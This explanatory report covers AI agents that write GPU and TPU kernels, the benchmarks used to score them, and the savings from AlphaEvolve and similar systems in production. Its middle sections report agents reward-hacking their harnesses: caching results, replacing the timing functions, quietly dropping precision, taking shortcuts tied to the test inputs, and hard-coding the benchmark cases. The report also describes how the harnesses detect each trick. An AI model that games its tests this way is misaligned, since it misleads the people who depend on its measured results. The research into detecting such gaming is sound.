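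Wang and colleagues compared two ways of widening the search beyond a single refining agent. The first ran five agents separately and kept the fastest kernel that any of them found. Its average speedup was 1.62, well above the best single run, so different runs must have done best on different kernels. The second, beam search, gave each candidate two rounds and kept only the three fastest at each stage. It reached 1.48. They attribute the difference to the short trial, because some good ideas need several rounds before they even compile, and beam search tends to discard them. In 16 of the 50 tasks, none of the five separate agents found a kernel faster than the compiler's version.

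Google's experts wrote kernels by hand for eight of the tasks, and Janapa Reddi and colleagues tuned the block sizes of those kernels before using them as a baseline. The table shows the speedups over XLA.

| Kernel | Hand-written | Best of five MaxKernel runs |
|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | 2.47 | 2.37 |
| Grouped-query attention | 2.40 | 2.51 |
| Multi-head latent attention | 4.26 | 3.87 |
| Sparse attention | 2.45 | 5.03 |
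| Paged attention | 2.41 | 6.74 |
| Ragged paged attention | 4.65 | 1.42 |
| Plain matrix multiplication | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Matrix multiplication for experts | 1.69 | 2.39 |
| Average (geometric mean) | 2.43 | 2.69 |

The agents' higher average depends on one kernel, paged attention, which handles context stored in scattered blocks of memory. Without it, the averages would be 2.36 for the agents and 2.43 for the experts, so the two are about level on this set. Their strengths differ from kernel to kernel. The experts kept a large lead on ragged paged attention, which also handles texts of different lengths. Neither gained much on plain matrix multiplication, which the compiler already handles well.

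MaxKernel also repaired a newer version of the ragged paged attention kernel, which crashed or hung when its input had padding on the left. The padding led to negative sizes, so the agents added instructions that keep the sizes within bounds, with almost no loss of speed.

### A contest kernel that agents wrote

In 2026 the machine learning systems conference MLSys held a contest in which teams used AI to write kernels for FlashInfer, a library used to serve language models. Judges scored the kernels on correctness and speed on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The agent had to do everything in one mode, while a person could help in the other.

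A University of Washington team won awards in three categories of the CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026, which had 245 submissions. The team's own account, *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026), reports that no human wrote or edited a line of kernel code. The team used two agents interchangeably, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT 5.5.

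Their first place came in a track for the gated delta rule, an operation that some newer models use instead of ordinary attention. Instead of looking back at every earlier token, the gated delta rule keeps a running summary of the text, a matrix S of fixed size, and updates it at each token. It first shrinks the old summary, S′ = αS, and then corrects it:

new S = S′ + β (v − S′k) kᵀ

The vector k is the token's key, and v is the value to store under that key in the summary. S′k is the value the summary currently holds there, so the part in parentheses is the error. The number β sets how much of the error to correct, and α sets how much of the old summary to keep.

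Each update depends on the summary left by the previous token. A simple kernel would therefore process the text one token at a time, in steps too small to keep a GPU's matrix units busy. FlashInfer's documentation uses the term "chunked" for the version that handles prefill, the stage in which a model reads its input. This version computes the combined effect of a block of tokens and applies it to the summary at once, which turns many small steps into matrix multiplications.

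The agent first wrote the kernel in Triton, a Python-like language whose compiler handles many of the details of a GPU. The team chose Triton because they wanted only correct results at this stage, and it was the quickest way to get them. Once that version matched the PyTorch reference, the agent translated it into CUDA, which gives control over the details that Triton hides. The agent then profiled the kernel with Nsight Compute, guessed what was slowing it down, edited the code and measured again.

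In the assisted mode, a person chose what to work on next, usually in a single sentence, and never opened the code. One suggestion was to use the tensor cores, the GPU's matrix units. Another was warp specialization, in which some groups of threads only load data while others calculate, so that the calculations do not have to wait for memory. The agent could also check for bank conflicts, which occur when threads need the same section of on-chip memory and have to take turns. When the least improved test case turned out to have small inputs, the person suggested choosing the order of work by input size. Kamahori and colleagues also mention a dead end involving bank conflicts and the order of additions, which they think an agent should record so that it does not repeat the search.

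In the autonomous mode, the agent also chose the strategy, and its entry took first place in the gated delta rule track. The assisted entry came second. Since the contest gave separate awards for the two modes, the placings are weak evidence that the agent did better without help. According to LMSYS's *Agent-Assisted SGLang Development* (2026), another system, Kernel Design Agents, produced the winning solution in the contest, and developers have since applied its approach to ten kernel tasks in SGLang.

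Google's MaxKernel wrote kernels for the same operation on TPUs. For the version in the Qwen3-Next model, they cut the forward pass from 17.1 to 10.5 milliseconds and a whole training step from 84.5 to 18.0. By subtraction, the backward pass fell from about 67 milliseconds to less than 8. This was a far larger gain than in the forward pass, but the original backward pass was slow enough to leave plenty of room for improvement.

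### Do agents make compilers unnecessary?

If an agent can write kernels directly, the compiler may seem unnecessary. *Do AI Agents Make ML Compilers Obsolete?*, by the blogger maderix, describes the radical version of this idea, in which the AI is given the operation, the chip and the performance target and writes CUDA with nothing in between. One of its examples is KernelEvolve, the agent system that Meta uses on its production kernels.

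Engineers at Together AI, which serves open models to customers, used to write megakernels by hand, each fusing many of a model's operations into one program. The company's *Last year we built megakernels. This year we deleted them* describes how agents now rewrite and fuse the kernels instead. On an Nvidia B200, the agents' version of Llama 3.2 1B produced 2,118 tokens a second, 28 percent more than the hand-written version's 1,649. Larger models may gain less from this kind of fusion, because Llama 3.2 1B is very small for such a chip and delays in launching kernels probably take up an unusually large share of its time.

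Much of the dispute concerns the intermediate representation, the simplified form of a program that a compiler works on. In *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, Barber (2026), who works on the Triton compiler at Meta, reports that agents at Together reached higher speeds when they got the source code than when they got one such representation, a compiler's graph of operations. Together's engineers had expected the graph to help agents find their way through complicated code, but it could not express some of the best optimizations. The agents with source code reached higher speeds even though they spent about 20 percent of their time reading it.

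The developers of TVM, an open-source compiler, draw a different conclusion. Barber quotes them as accepting that agents may handle the low-level details themselves. But they regard kernel writing as a search in which every attempt takes time and money, and an agent that has to invent compiler tools for each kernel spends part of its budget doing so. A shared representation lets many agents use the same tools, including checkers for memory access and synchronization. The TVM developers have also formalized their representation in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to make kernels cheap to verify. They imagine a future in which "we may no longer need a compiler that actually compiles anything" but still need the infrastructure for understanding and checking programs.

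The shared representation helps only if it exposes the choices an agent needs to make. The developers of Apache TVM (2026) consider Triton a good design for established kernels because it hides so much, including how threads divide the work and how data moves. Their new language, TIRx, leaves more of these choices to the kernel's author. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *CAKE*, designing the compiler and the agent together because most agents treat the compiler as a black box they cannot change.

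OpenAI has been changing Triton for a related reason. Triton used to automatically replace a multiplication followed by an addition with a single instruction, which is faster but rounds the result once instead of twice. A small edit could trigger or prevent the replacement, changing the kernel's speed and numerical results. Barber reports that OpenAI removed the automatic replacement and put the instruction into its own kernels explicitly. An agent can now see the effect of each edit more clearly, but it has more decisions to make.

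*LLMs Will Not Replace AI Compilers. They Will Call Them* (Klaiber, 2026) argues that language models need far too much computation to do a compiler's work. A compiler plans a chip's memory in milliseconds, while a language model would need thousands of tokens, each taking billions of operations, to reach the same plan. Klaiber expects models to call compilers, just as an AI system asked to convert a video calls a video encoder instead of working out the pixels itself. He also expects models to write many of the kernels and parts of the compilers.

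Klaiber's argument is strongest for code that changes often. Researchers who try a new model design every day need tolerable speed right away, and a compiler gives them that with little effort. An agent's search makes more sense for a kernel that will run for months. Even then, agents have still used compilers. Kernel Forge sends its CUDA code through Nvidia's compiler, and the Washington team relied on Triton's to get a correct first version. The disagreement is over how many decisions the compiler should make on its own, and the answer may change as models improve. When Together's engineers gave their agents a library of background knowledge, speedups were 25 to 31 percent lower than without it in the same amount of time. Strategies from human experts did worse than simply telling the agents to make the forward pass as fast as possible. Barber noticed that the failed aids looked much like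 the standard advice on building agents from about six months earlier.

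## Are AI-written kernels correct, and how near the hardware limit do they come?

A harness's results depend on which inputs it tests and how slow its baseline is, and researchers have found serious problems with both.

### KernelBench and its slow baseline

KernelBench (Ouyang et al., 2025) set the pattern for most later tests. Its main part has 250 problems: 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations that a programmer can fuse, and 50 complete models. For each problem, a language model gets ordinary PyTorch code and must write a faster kernel. The usual score is the share of problems on which the kernel is correct and faster than PyTorch in its default mode, which launches a separate kernel for every operation.

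That baseline is easy to beat. KernelBench problems use 32-bit numbers, and by default PyTorch multiplies 32-bit matrices on the GPU's general-purpose units instead of its much faster matrix units. Changing one setting moves the work to the matrix units at slightly lower precision, which can make large multiplications up to eight times as fast. A generated kernel can therefore get a large speedup with no new idea, by turning on the same option and calling Nvidia's standard library.

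*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a faster PyTorch baseline and stricter correctness tests change the results. Seven models each wrote five kernels per problem without seeing any test results, and only the fastest correct one counted. GPT-5.5 did best. Its kernels averaged 1.43 times the speed of PyTorch under the original rules, but only 0.88 times once PyTorch used the matrix units and the tests were stricter. The other six models averaged between 0.47 and 0.80. GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53 percent of the problems.

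The result looks better for AI in 16-bit arithmetic, where PyTorch uses the matrix units anyway. There, GPT-5.5's kernels for the fused chains were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch. This is probably the more relevant figure, because large models mostly run in 16-bit or smaller formats. But PyTorch was launching each operation separately. Its own compiler, which fuses many operations automatically, would have been a tougher baseline.

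The speed of AI-written kernels relative to default PyTorch also depends on the chip. *KernelBenchX* (2026) found that 46.6 percent of correct AI-written kernels were slower than default PyTorch, and the median speedup was 1.0008 times, or almost none. The share of slower kernels was 18 percent on Nvidia's A100 and 76 percent on its L20.

### The speed-of-light bound

The speed-of-light bound gives a target that does not depend on anyone's software. Nvidia's own kernel teams measure their work against it. In its simplest form it is the roofline model written as a time:

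shortest time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak arithmetic rate) and (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Taking the larger of the two assumes that the chip calculates and moves data at the same time, with perfect overlap.

The hard part is counting the operations and bytes correctly. Huang, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *SOLAR*, first asked the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the bound directly. It was right on 224 of 270 KernelBench problems but on only 19 of the 50 complete models, and 20 of its 46 errors were off by more than a factor of ten. With SOLAR, the model therefore only has to rewrite the PyTorch code as simple loops, which a program can check. SOLAR runs the loops, compares their output with the original program's, and sends any mismatch back to the model for correction. Ordinary code then reads the matrix sizes from the loops and calculates the bound. A wrong translation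 could pass if the sample inputs didn't expose it, but Huang and colleagues never saw a program run faster than its bound.

One example multiplies an input of 2 × 128 × 256 numbers by a 256 × 512 matrix, adds a constant to each column, and multiplies the result by a 512 × 64 matrix. This takes 83.9 million arithmetic operations. If each multiplication has its own kernel, the two kernels move 2.03 million bytes, which takes at least 1.00 microsecond on an H100. About half of that traffic is the intermediate result, 131,072 numbers of four bytes each, which one kernel writes to memory and the other reads back. A fused kernel, which does both multiplications, would move 0.99 million bytes. It would take at least 0.82 microseconds, a limit set by arithmetic rather than memory traffic.

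Fusion lowers the bound on a kernel's running time, but limited on-chip memory raises it. A kernel that works on large matrices cannot keep everything on the chip, so it has to load some numbers more than once. In Huang and colleagues' evaluation, accounting for these repeated loads roughly doubled the bound, and raised it by as much as ten times for some programs. So how close a kernel seems to the hardware limit can depend a lot on which bound the researchers use.

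### SOL-ExecBench

Nvidia built *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) around this bound and released it in March 2026. A language model extracted 7,400 computations from 124 recent AI models, about half of them language models. After sampling, expert review and automatic checks, 235 problems remained. Of these, 94 are single operations, 82 are larger blocks such as a whole layer of a model, 33 use 8-bit or 4-bit formats, and 26 come from FlashInfer's serving kernels. A fifth of the problems are backward passes, which KernelBench lacks. Kernels run on Nvidia's B200, usually at about 16 input sizes per problem.

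The score compares three running times, those of the new kernel, a baseline kernel and the speed-of-light bound:

score = (baseline − bound) ÷ ((kernel − bound) + (baseline − bound))

A kernel as slow as the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the bound is 50, a kernel that takes 75 microseconds scores 50 ÷ (25 + 50), or 0.67, and one that takes 200 scores 0.25. An incorrect kernel scores zero. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

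To get strong baselines, Lin and colleagues ran several AI agents on each problem for several rounds, and each round could build on valid kernels from earlier ones. The agents could use only PyTorch and standard Python packages, so they could not write their own CUDA code. Their best kernels had a median score of 0.732 relative to the original PyTorch code. The median was lowest for single operations, at 0.688, and highest for the FlashInfer problems, at 0.789.

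A score of 0.732 means that the kernel closed about 63 percent of the gap between PyTorch's running time and the bound, not that it reached 73 percent of the chip's maximum speed. If PyTorch takes ten times as long as the bound, a kernel with this score takes 4.3 times as long as the bound. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the bound. A kernel can be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times as long as the bound.

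The agents' kernels are now the baseline for new entries on Nvidia's public leaderboard, so an entry must match them, not just PyTorch, to score 0.5. Nvidia may replace these baselines as better kernels appear, so scores from different releases will not be directly comparable.

### How kernels cheat, and how harnesses catch them

While making the baselines, the agents submitted about 4,000 kernels, and Nvidia's harness flagged 589 of them, or 14.5 percent, for reward hacking.

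In 67 submissions, the kernel calculated the result once, during the correctness check, then saved it and returned the saved copy in every timed run. Nvidia's harness now copies the inputs to a new memory address before each run, so a kernel can't recognize a repeated input by its address. The harness also repeats the correctness check with new random inputs.

A subtler case involved recording a sequence of kernel launches and replaying it, a technique that also sped up DeepSeek-V3 training. The kernel gave the right answer while the harness was making the recording. However, it sent its work to a different queue from the one being recorded, so the recording was empty and every replay finished almost instantly. This could have been an ordinary bug, but an automatic search would still have kept the kernel because its answer was correct and its measured time was excellent.

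Other submissions tampered with the clock, and 134 of them replaced the functions that measure elapsed time with their own versions. The harness now checks the memory addresses of these functions before and after each run.

The most common trick, with 259 cases, was to calculate in 16-bit numbers and convert the result to the required 32 bits. This is sometimes legitimate, because some calculations don't need 32 bits, and Nvidia allows it if the result stays within a tight error tolerance. But *CuTeGen* (2026) warns that lower precision can quietly make a larger system unreliable. It reports that its agent system never used this trick to win on KernelBench, partly because the prompts told the model to preserve precision.

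A kernel can pass a correctness test by taking a shortcut that works only on the test's inputs. KernelBench draws its inputs from between 0 and 1. One of its problems is ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that checked whether the input had the same shape as in the test and, if so, returned it unchanged. Since the test contained no negative numbers, the answer was correct, and the kernel appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues now repeat every correctness test with the inputs multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The negative inputs catch most of these shortcuts.

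KernelBench's tolerance is another weak point. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) found that an all-zero output passed the benchmark's check on 4 of 60 single-operation problems. The check allows a fixed absolute error, so zeros pass whenever the correct numbers are small enough. For instance, a softmax over 10,000 entries produces numbers that average 0.0001, so an output of zeros would be well within a tolerance of 0.001. Nvidia's harness rejects all-zero outputs unless the reference is also trivial.

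These defenses catch most of the cheating. Zhang and colleagues had two language models review the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch after the stricter tests, and found only four real hacks. But the models that wrote the kernels had one attempt at each, and an agent that sees its score after every attempt has many more chances to find a loophole.

### Wins that disappear on new inputs

A kernel can legitimately pass every check and still be much less useful than its score suggests. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on 22 GPU tasks, 10 from scientific computing and 12 from cryptography, on an Apple M1 Pro. In each of 10 to 15 rounds, the model revised the best kernel so far, and the harness kept the revision if it scored higher on a few known configurations (sizes and other settings). After the search, Gallego also ran the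 final kernel on a configuration the search had never timed.

The models produced 53 kernels that were at least 5 percent faster than the starting kernel on the known configurations. On the new configuration, 16 of them (30 percent) lost this advantage. Two of these losses were harmless, because the starting kernel was already close to the hardware limit there and no kernel could have been much faster. The other 14 kernels were fitted to the test in some way.

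Most of these kernels had a fast path for exactly the cases in the test. One cryptographic task has a parameter called the degree, which was always 2 during the search. Claude Opus 4.7 added special code for degree 2, called it "the benchmark case" in its explanation, and left slower general code for other degrees. The kernel ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting kernel in the test, but 0.90 times as fast when the degree was 3. The task description forbade hard-coding such values. The kernel followed this rule literally by reading the degree at run time and then choosing a path.

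Two of the kernels gave wrong answers on the new configuration. One of them, by Gemini, had been 36.5 times as fast as the starting kernel in the test. Reading the code often isn't enough to find problems like these. Gallego traced one wrong answer to a constant that was off by 5 in more than 8 billion. In another task, Claude sped up a routine that the tested configuration used 3 times per thread. The new configuration used it 15 times, which filled the chip's registers, and the kernel ran at a third of its original speed. The kernel had no new branches, so a search for suspicious ones would have missed the problem.

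The models weren't told to cheat, and whether writing a kernel for one input shape counts as cheating depends on what the kernel is for. Zhang and colleagues treat it as legitimate optimization, and they're right if the kernel will only see that shape. Gallego's tasks, however, explicitly asked for kernels that work in general. The specialization seems to come largely from the search. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026), models asked to write kernels for ten input sizes without a search chose nearly the same settings for every size.

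Gallego's remedy is to check the final kernel's answers and also time it on configurations that a model cannot guess. Problem sizes that are not powers of two worked well, because the models had guessed powers of two. The configurations must also stay secret. Three of the task descriptions accidentally revealed the final test, and in each case at least one model wrote special code for it. One such kernel by GPT-5.5 ran 2.31 times as fast as the starting kernel on the final test. When Gallego removed the hint and repeated the search, the new kernel ran only 0.68 times as fast as the starting kernel. The 30 percent rate comes from a single laptop chip, with only one search for each model and task, so the rate on data-center GPUs could be quite different.

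### Kernels from production traces

Benchmarks made of separate problems usually give a rare operation the same weight as one that runs all day. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead weights each operation by how much accelerator time it uses on Alibaba's servers. The benchmark's 30 operations and 440 input shapes come from 1,303 profiles collected on clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators. The top five operations account for about 64 percent of the total weight, and one attention operation alone accounts for 36 percent.

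Six AI agents wrote kernels for a non-Nvidia accelerator that Alibaba does not name. They had to use FlyDSL, a programming language that hardly appears in the models' training data, so they could not rely much on memorized code. The agents saw the reference code and the shapes, but not the hardware limits used for scoring or the names of the production kernels.

| Model | Correct | Accelerator time spent in FlyDSL code | Weighted share of the hardware limit | Median speed relative to production kernel |
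|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 71.6% | 10.7% | 0.85 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.0% | 78.5% | 5.9% | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 84.8% | 43.8% | 4.7% | 0.19 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.5% | 40.1% | 4.3% | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.3% | 36.4% | 1.2% | 0.12 |
| GLM-5.1 | 46.2% | 38.6% | 1.5% | 0.33 |

As the second column of numbers shows, many kernels also passed without doing the computation themselves, by calling PyTorch's attention function or a ready-made library kernel. Qwen3.7-Max got 84.8 percent of its kernels right, but FlyDSL code accounted for less than half of the accelerator time. Of the 683 failures in the whole test, 257 were kernels that ran normally and returned an array of the right shape but with the wrong numbers.

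The best weighted share of the hardware limit, 10.7 percent, is low, but production kernels are also far from the limit. On the typical operation, GPT-5.5 reached about 13 percent of the limit and 85 percent of the production kernel's speed, which puts the production kernel at roughly 15 percent of the limit. For operations so small that launching the kernel takes most of the time, the production kernel is a more useful comparison than the hardware limit.

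The agents did much worse on operations limited by arithmetic than on those limited by memory bandwidth. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a median of only 0.9 percent of the hardware limit on arithmetic-limited operations, compared with 20.7 percent on bandwidth-limited ones. GPT-5.5 reached 7.4 percent on arithmetic-limited operations, and it had the higher weighted score because the operations that use the most time tend to be of this kind.

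Yang and colleagues then gave two of the models a profiler-driven search and a library of 298 example kernels and 244 documents on optimization. On three operations, both models' kernels went from slower than the production kernel to between 1.06 and 1.31 times its speed. In the most extreme case, Qwen's first version of the gated delta rule kernel took 2.8 milliseconds, against 95 microseconds for the production kernel. With the library it took 79 microseconds. The library contained a FlyDSL kernel for this operation, so the model was adapting expert code. Each result comes from one input shape and a single timed run. Still, the library helped here, while background knowledge slowed Together AI's agents down. A likely reason is that models already have good knowledge of CUDA but very little of FlyDSL.

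### Agents against experts

Baidu's engineers entered the same MLSys contest as the University of Washington team and compared human-guided agents with an autonomous search program called LoongFlow. The guided agents, mainly GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the code, while people collected reference code, wrote reusable instructions for the agents, changed models when progress stalled and decided which kernels to accept. LoongFlow worked without that help. Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026) report in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* that the guided agents produced the faster version of all five kernels, and that these ran between 1.12 and 29.68 times as fast as FlashInfer's. LoongFlow's kernels were 1.35 to 13.25 times slower than the guided ones, and two were slower than FlashInfer's.

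The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human guidance, because the autonomous runs also used different search software. The biggest gap between guided and autonomous kernels was on the prefill kernel for the gated delta rule, where the autonomous version was only 3 percent faster than FlashInfer's. Yet in that contest track, the Washington team's autonomous entry, made with newer models, finished ahead of its human-guided one.

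*D2K-BENCH* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a cleaner experiment because it changes only the guidance. It gave five models 26 kernel tasks on an Nvidia B200, with up to 350 turns per task. Every model did each task twice, once on its own and once with written advice about the algorithm, data movement and the low-level tricks experts use for that kernel. The advice contained no expert code. The score is the average speed relative to the first correct kernel that another model, Claude Fable 5, wrote for each task, with a failed task counted as 0.5. PyTorch scores 0.056, and the expert kernels, from widely used libraries such as vLLM and FlashAttention, score 2.33.

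| Model | Correct without advice (of 26) | Score without advice | Score with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 26 | 2.68 | 3.33 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 | 1.38 | 2.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 | 1.31 | 2.01 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21 | 1.18 | 1.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 22 | 1.16 | 1.38 |

Without advice, GPT-6 Astra's kernels were 15 percent faster than the experts', and with advice they were 43 percent faster. Claude Opus 4.8 matched the experts only with advice. Some of Astra's lead may come from specialization, because the agents knew the exact sizes on which the harness would time their kernels, while library kernels have to work for many users. Again, a large speedup over PyTorch did not mean expert-level speed. Without advice, Claude Opus 4.8's kernels were about 25 times as fast as PyTorch but only 59 percent as fast as the experts'.

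Li and colleagues also wanted to use Nvidia's speed-of-light score, but its bound assumes the arithmetic in the PyTorch reference, so some kernels ran faster than the bound and got scores above 1 or even below 0. One task comes from Muon, an optimizer that repeatedly multiplies a large rectangular matrix *X* by its own transpose and uses the result to update *X*. The simple method updates the whole 4,096 by 11,008 matrix in each of five steps. The expert method does most of the computation on 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, where a multiplication takes 37 percent as much arithmetic, and updates the large matrix only twice. Both give the same answer within rounding error. An agent that finds a better algorithm can therefore beat the bound without cheating, and a harness that treats any time below the bound as a sign of cheating would wrongly flag it.

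### How much of a real model these kernels reach

Agarwal and colleagues profiled seven models and found that the kinds of kernel an AI can usefully replace took 8.9 to 58.2 percent of the running time. Language models were at the low end. Transformers, the usual design for language models, spent 80 to 86 percent of their time in Nvidia's matrix multiplication library and FlashAttention, which experts have optimized for years. Agarwal and colleagues estimated a realistic gain of about 1 percent for a whole transformer, and the replaceable share shrinks as models grow.

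Recommendation models offered more room for improvement. In one of them, kernels that could be sped up took 58.2 percent of the running time, most of it in a single kernel that looks up stored data about users and items. AI-written kernels beat PyTorch on 5 of 12 such problems (41.7 percent), with a median speedup of 1.552 times. That speedup cuts a kernel's running time by 36 percent, so the projected saving for the whole model is 0.582 × 0.36 × 0.417, or almost 9 percent of its running time.

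The 1 percent figure for transformers assumes that AI can't improve the two kernels that matter most, which newer results make doubtful. With the library, Claude Opus 4.7 beat Alibaba's production attention kernel by 17 percent on one input shape. In Alibaba's benchmark, one attention operation takes 36 percent of the time, so the same gain on it would cut the total time by about 5 percent. Matrix multiplication looks harder to improve, since neither Google's agents nor its experts could beat the compiler by much.

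Most of these tests concern serving a finished model to users. Alibaba's covers only that, and four fifths of Nvidia's problems are forward passes. The tests also time each kernel alone, usually on one chip with a fixed clock speed, so they would have missed the normalization kernel problem that slowed Beam's whole training run. They often don't measure memory use. Zhang and colleagues found that 28 percent of GPT-5.5's correct kernels had higher peak memory use than PyTorch, which could crash a job on a chip whose memory is nearly full. All of the tests accept small numerical errors in a single call without checking how those errors affect a model over thousands of training steps.

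## What have AI-made kernels and schedulers saved in production?

Timing a single kernel in a benchmark gives little idea of how much computing a company saves by using it. Google and Meta have each published savings from an AI system whose output they run in production. Google's best-known figures for AlphaEvolve are 0.7 and 1 percent, while Meta's for KernelEvolve are 25 and 60 percent. The figures differ mostly because they are percentages of different things.

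### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve uses the kind of evolutionary search that Kernel-Smith later adopted for kernels, but it works on any program that a computer can score. The user supplies a program that runs, however crude, marks the parts that may change, and provides a function that runs any version and returns one or more scores (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025, *AlphaEvolve*).

The language model usually proposes each change as a list of passages to find and replace, so it can edit a long program without rewriting it. The 2025 version used the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many candidates and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. The search needs thousands of candidates, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions, so it is practical to use around 100 hours of computing to test each one.

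For its two best-known production results, Google had AlphaEvolve write rules rather than kernels. These rules are short functions that repeatedly make one kind of choice, such as which machine gets a job or how large the blocks of a matrix should be. A bad rule wastes time but can't produce a wrong answer, so this approach avoids most of the correctness problems of AI-written kernels.

### Stranded resources and the Borg rule

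Borg assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centers. Each job needs some processor capacity and memory. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if half its processor cores are idle. Those idle cores are called stranded resources.

Suppose four jobs arrive at two empty machines, each with 16 cores and 64 gigabytes of memory. The first two jobs need 4 cores and 32 gigabytes each, and the other two need 12 cores and 32 gigabytes each. A scheduler that fills one machine before using the next puts the first two jobs together, where they use all the memory and leave 8 cores idle. The third job goes to the other machine, and the fourth has to wait. All four would have fitted if the scheduler had put one small and one large job on each machine.

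Borg first finds the machines that have room for a job and then ranks them, partly by a score. AlphaEvolve's rule calculates this score from *c*, the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m*, the share of its free memory:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The rule picks the machine with the highest score. The two ratios add up to 2 when the job takes equal shares of both resources, and to more when the shares differ. The rule therefore steers jobs away from machines where they would use up one resource and leave the other unused. In the example, the second job would take a third of the remaining cores and all of the remaining memory on the machine running the first job, for a score of −4.67. On the empty machine it would take a quarter of the cores and half the memory, for a score of −3.25. The rule picks the empty machine, and both large jobs then fit.

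AlphaEvolve began with Borg's existing scheduling rule. It scored candidates in a simulator that replayed past jobs and machine capacity, and Google tested the winner on more recent records before rolling it out to the whole fleet. Measurements after the rollout showed that the new rule recovers an average of 0.7 percent of the fleet's computing resources. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a shorter announcement from that May, adds that the rule had been in production for over a year, so it dates from spring 2024 or earlier. Google chose the rule over a neural network partly because engineers can read and debug it.

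This is the strongest of Google's figures because the baseline was the rule in daily use, the measurement came from live machines, and the gain applies to the entire fleet. Its relevance to AI is less clear because the rule uses only processor capacity and memory. A large training job usually waits for enough free accelerators in the right arrangement, which the rule doesn't address. Google has not reported how the 0.7 percent divides between ordinary servers and machines with accelerators.

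### A 23 percent faster kernel and a 1 percent shorter run

A TPU kernel processes matrices in blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the matrices, the memory that neighboring operations need and details of the compiler. Google's engineers used to find it either by trying many sizes automatically, which interrupted researchers whenever a shape changed, or by writing a rule by hand, which took a long time and required deep knowledge of the chip.

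AlphaEvolve rewrote the rule for one matrix multiplication kernel that Google uses to train Gemini, its family of language models. Google collected the matrix shapes that the kernel's users needed. The search timed each candidate rule on real TPUs with half of these shapes, and Google used the other half to test whether the winning rule worked on new shapes. The kernel ran 23 percent faster on average than with the experts' rule, and Gemini's training time fell by 1 percent. The search took days. Novikov and colleagues put the engineering work it replaced at several months, while Google DeepMind's announcement puts it at weeks.

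Amdahl's law explains how 23 percent becomes 1 percent. If a kernel takes a share *p* of a program's running time, and someone makes the kernel *s* times as fast, then

share of running time saved = p × (1 − 1/s)

If "23 percent faster" means 1.23 times the speed, the kernel's running time fell by 19 percent, so the kernel must have originally taken about 5 percent of the training time for the whole run to shorten by 1 percent. If Google meant that the kernel's running time fell by 23 percent, the share was about 4 percent. Google rounded the 1 percent, so the true share could be anywhere from 2 to 8 percent.

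The law also limits how much a faster kernel could have saved. This one took 5 percent of the running time, so even cutting its time to zero would have shortened Gemini's training by only 5 percent. Matrix multiplication as a whole takes much more than 5 percent of a language model's running time, so this kernel was probably one of several. The same speedup on kernels that together take half of the running time would save about 9 percent.

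One percent of a large run is still a lot of computing. Beam's pretraining used about 3.2 million GPU-hours, so 1 percent is about 32,000 GPU-hours.

### Google results that are harder to value

AlphaEvolve's largest kernel speedup at Google was 32 percent, on FlashAttention in one configuration of a model that the company serves on GPUs. It also made the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and outputs 15 percent faster. AlphaEvolve edited the intermediate representation produced by Google's XLA compiler, which people rarely edit and which the compiler had already optimized heavily. The test harness compared each edit with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

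Google has not reported whether it deployed this kernel or how much faster the whole model became. If the kernel took 36 percent of the model's running time, as the most time-consuming attention operation did in Alibaba's benchmark, the speedup would cut the total by about 9 percent.

AlphaEvolve also found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit of the TPU's matrix unit, and Google adopted the simpler circuit for an upcoming chip. But the company's standard design software found the same simplification at a later stage, so the chip might have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

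Google DeepMind's May update, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that Google now regularly uses AlphaEvolve to design TPUs. In two days, the system found better cache replacement policies, the rules for which data to drop from fast memory when it fills up. Similar work had previously taken people months. AlphaEvolve also reduced write amplification, the ratio of data written to storage to data the system was asked to write, by 20 percent in Google's Spanner database. The update gives no new figures for fleet capacity or Gemini's training time.

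Outside Google, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models and improve the model's quality. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports that the search tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. Klarna's engineers credit "deep architectural rewrites", so some of the gain may come from changes to the model rather than faster code. The speedup was measured against Klarna's own training pipeline, which may have had more room for improvement than Google's because AI isn't Klarna's main business.

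### Magellan and the rules inside compilers

According to the 2026 update, AlphaEvolve's ideas for compilers also cut the storage footprint of software by nearly 9 percent. That figure probably comes from *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026), which used AlphaEvolve to rewrite the rules compilers use to make decisions.

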